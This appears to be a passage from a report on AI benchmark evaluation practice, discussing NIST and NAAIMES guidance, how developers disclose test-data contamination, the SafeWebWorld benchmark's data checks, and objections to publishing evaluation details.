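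NIST's guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and unfinished. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft on 30 January 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and the updates NIST listed through late November include no final version. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on capabilities, according to a passage quoted in Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, though many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

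Governments have also worked on shared guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document in July. In that document, NAAIMES (2026) leaves out refusal testing and other tests of safeguards. It also leaves out tests of agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

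An evaluator who wants to publish a refusal rate like Model X's therefore has to adapt guidance meant mainly for other kinds of test. NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much AI improves what people can do, so it does not supply the missing guidance. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

CAISI has changed its name since it published the advice on transcripts. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes working with industry through voluntary standards and agreements, so the center relies on developers' cooperation.

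### What developers disclose in practice

Commercial developers' public notes on leaked test data can be very brief. Ganhotra quotes two from 2026 model launches. OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic disclosed its memorisation screens for Claude Opus 4.7 in a footnote.

Anthropic's note is more informative because it reports a check the company ran, whereas OpenAI's is a general warning about the benchmark. As quoted, neither gives the number of suspect problems or explains how the company tried to keep test items out of training. Some developers of open models have published much more. The K2-Horizon developers gave their search method, match rates and the number of benchmarks they covered, and the Soofi S team traced its GPQA leak to a default file label.

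Launch announcements also include scores on private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the announcement did not disclose what the test contains or how it was vetted.

In July 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed a data leak in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its announcement of a model it had trained jointly with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's private coding benchmark. Cursor called the exact impact unclear, left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the codebase from the training data for future models.

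The note identifies the leaked material, the affected test and the direction of the error. It does not give the amount of code involved or explain how the company found the problem. If most CursorBench tasks draw on that codebase, there may have been no clean subset on which to report a second score. To measure the effect, the developers would have had to retrain the model without the code, so omitting the score was reasonable. However, the caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5*, still listed CursorBench among the results that month, so the correction may not have reached every page.

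Academic benchmark makers sometimes disclose far more. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeWebWorld, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which web actions an agent may carry out, which need clarification from the user and which it should block. It has 30,000 training, 1,000 development and 3,000 test records. Each record has fields for a hash of the exact input, the source dataset, the original identifier and the group of related scenarios it belongs to. The tested models never see these fields.

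Hu and colleagues grouped records before splitting the data, then found no exact or semantic matches between the training, development and test sets. Their results table does not give the similarity threshold, so readers cannot tell how similar two records had to be to count as a match.

The zero also does not rule out a different problem. Artificial scenarios make up 54.2% of the test records, and five public datasets supply the rest. All six sources supply training records too, so a model could learn patterns specific to each source, as Fomin's safety classifier may have done. The overlap table does not show this weakness, but Hu and colleagues checked for it and found that individual words, templates and scenario families still helped to predict the labels. They therefore warn against reading the scores as a measure of pure reasoning about security policy.

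In Hu and colleagues' study, one person reviewed all 3,000 test records against a checklist, with AI help to organise them and flag possible problems. Hu and colleagues state that they have no agreement figure because there was only one reviewer. This disclosure is more useful to readers than a high kappa from people who had seen each other's labels. But because the reviewer checked existing labels instead of writing new ones, they may have anchored on those labels and missed some errors.

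A second person could have labelled a random 300 records from scratch with about a tenth of the work. If the two had agreed on 90% of them, the standard error of the agreement rate would have been 1.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the labels had a serious problem.

### Objections and replies

Disclosure can spoil a test, because later models may train on published transcripts and solutions or find them online. Most items on the disclosure list carry little of this risk. For example, the ten entries in the disclosure for Model X reveal no requests or responses. Solutions carry the most risk, and CAISI suggests that benchmark makers could share them only on request or make them harder to copy automatically.

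Keeping everything secret also makes broken test items harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, and they could do so only because they could read the tasks. If test items stay private, an independent reviewer should still read them.

NIST has begun to offer an arrangement of this kind. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that process both images and text. Developers can submit models, and other organisations can supply test data. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST promises that data suppliers will get careful measurements of leading models without running the evaluation themselves. The arrangement prevents leaks before the test, but readers depend on NIST and the data suppliers to look for duplicates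 and bad labels.

Disclosure also takes time. Software can count near-duplicates among 400 prompts very quickly, but at one minute per response, each of the two human labellers in the Model X test would need almost seven hours. A small team with no budget for this could label a random sample, or state that it relied on a judge model nobody had checked. Evaluators only have to be open about what they did, so a report with several entries marked "not checked" still meets the list's requirements. A developer that uses a result to justify releasing a model has much less excuse for skipping checks.

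Trade secrets are a harder problem, because readers cannot see the training data and have to trust a search of it. One answer is restricted access, in which an outside auditor examines the confidential material and publishes only the findings. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. The two plan to study ways to run evaluations when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential.

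OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents a first trial on a commercial model. It also raises practical questions for organisations that want to use such technology, such as how to connect their systems without opening new holes in a firewall and how to keep working together when they update the software at different times.

A blind test keeps new items secret, but it cannot show whether older ones are in the training data. To check that, the auditor would have to run the overlap search on the developer's own files and publish the method, the threshold and the number of matches. The auditor would also need some assurance that the files were complete, since a developer could leave out the dataset that contained the leak. Restricted access therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, readers' need to trust the developer.

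The remaining objection is that disclosure punishes honest developers, as RewardBench's contamination flag can. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* compares this to economist George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Developers who are open about their data may likewise give up if secretive rivals keep outranking them.

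The essay proposes labeling every model's openness as a remedy. Individual scores could also be labeled "searched, no matches", "matches found, both scores given" or "no search disclosed". Readers should treat the last as unknown, not as clean. Soofi S's withdrawn GPQA score would then appear beside closed models' scores marked "no search disclosed", instead of looking like the only doubtful result in the table.

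Such labels would change developers' incentives only if customers and leaderboard operators gave less weight to scores with no disclosed search. A leaderboard could do this by ranking those scores separately, but it might lose some of the best-known models if their developers refused to take part.
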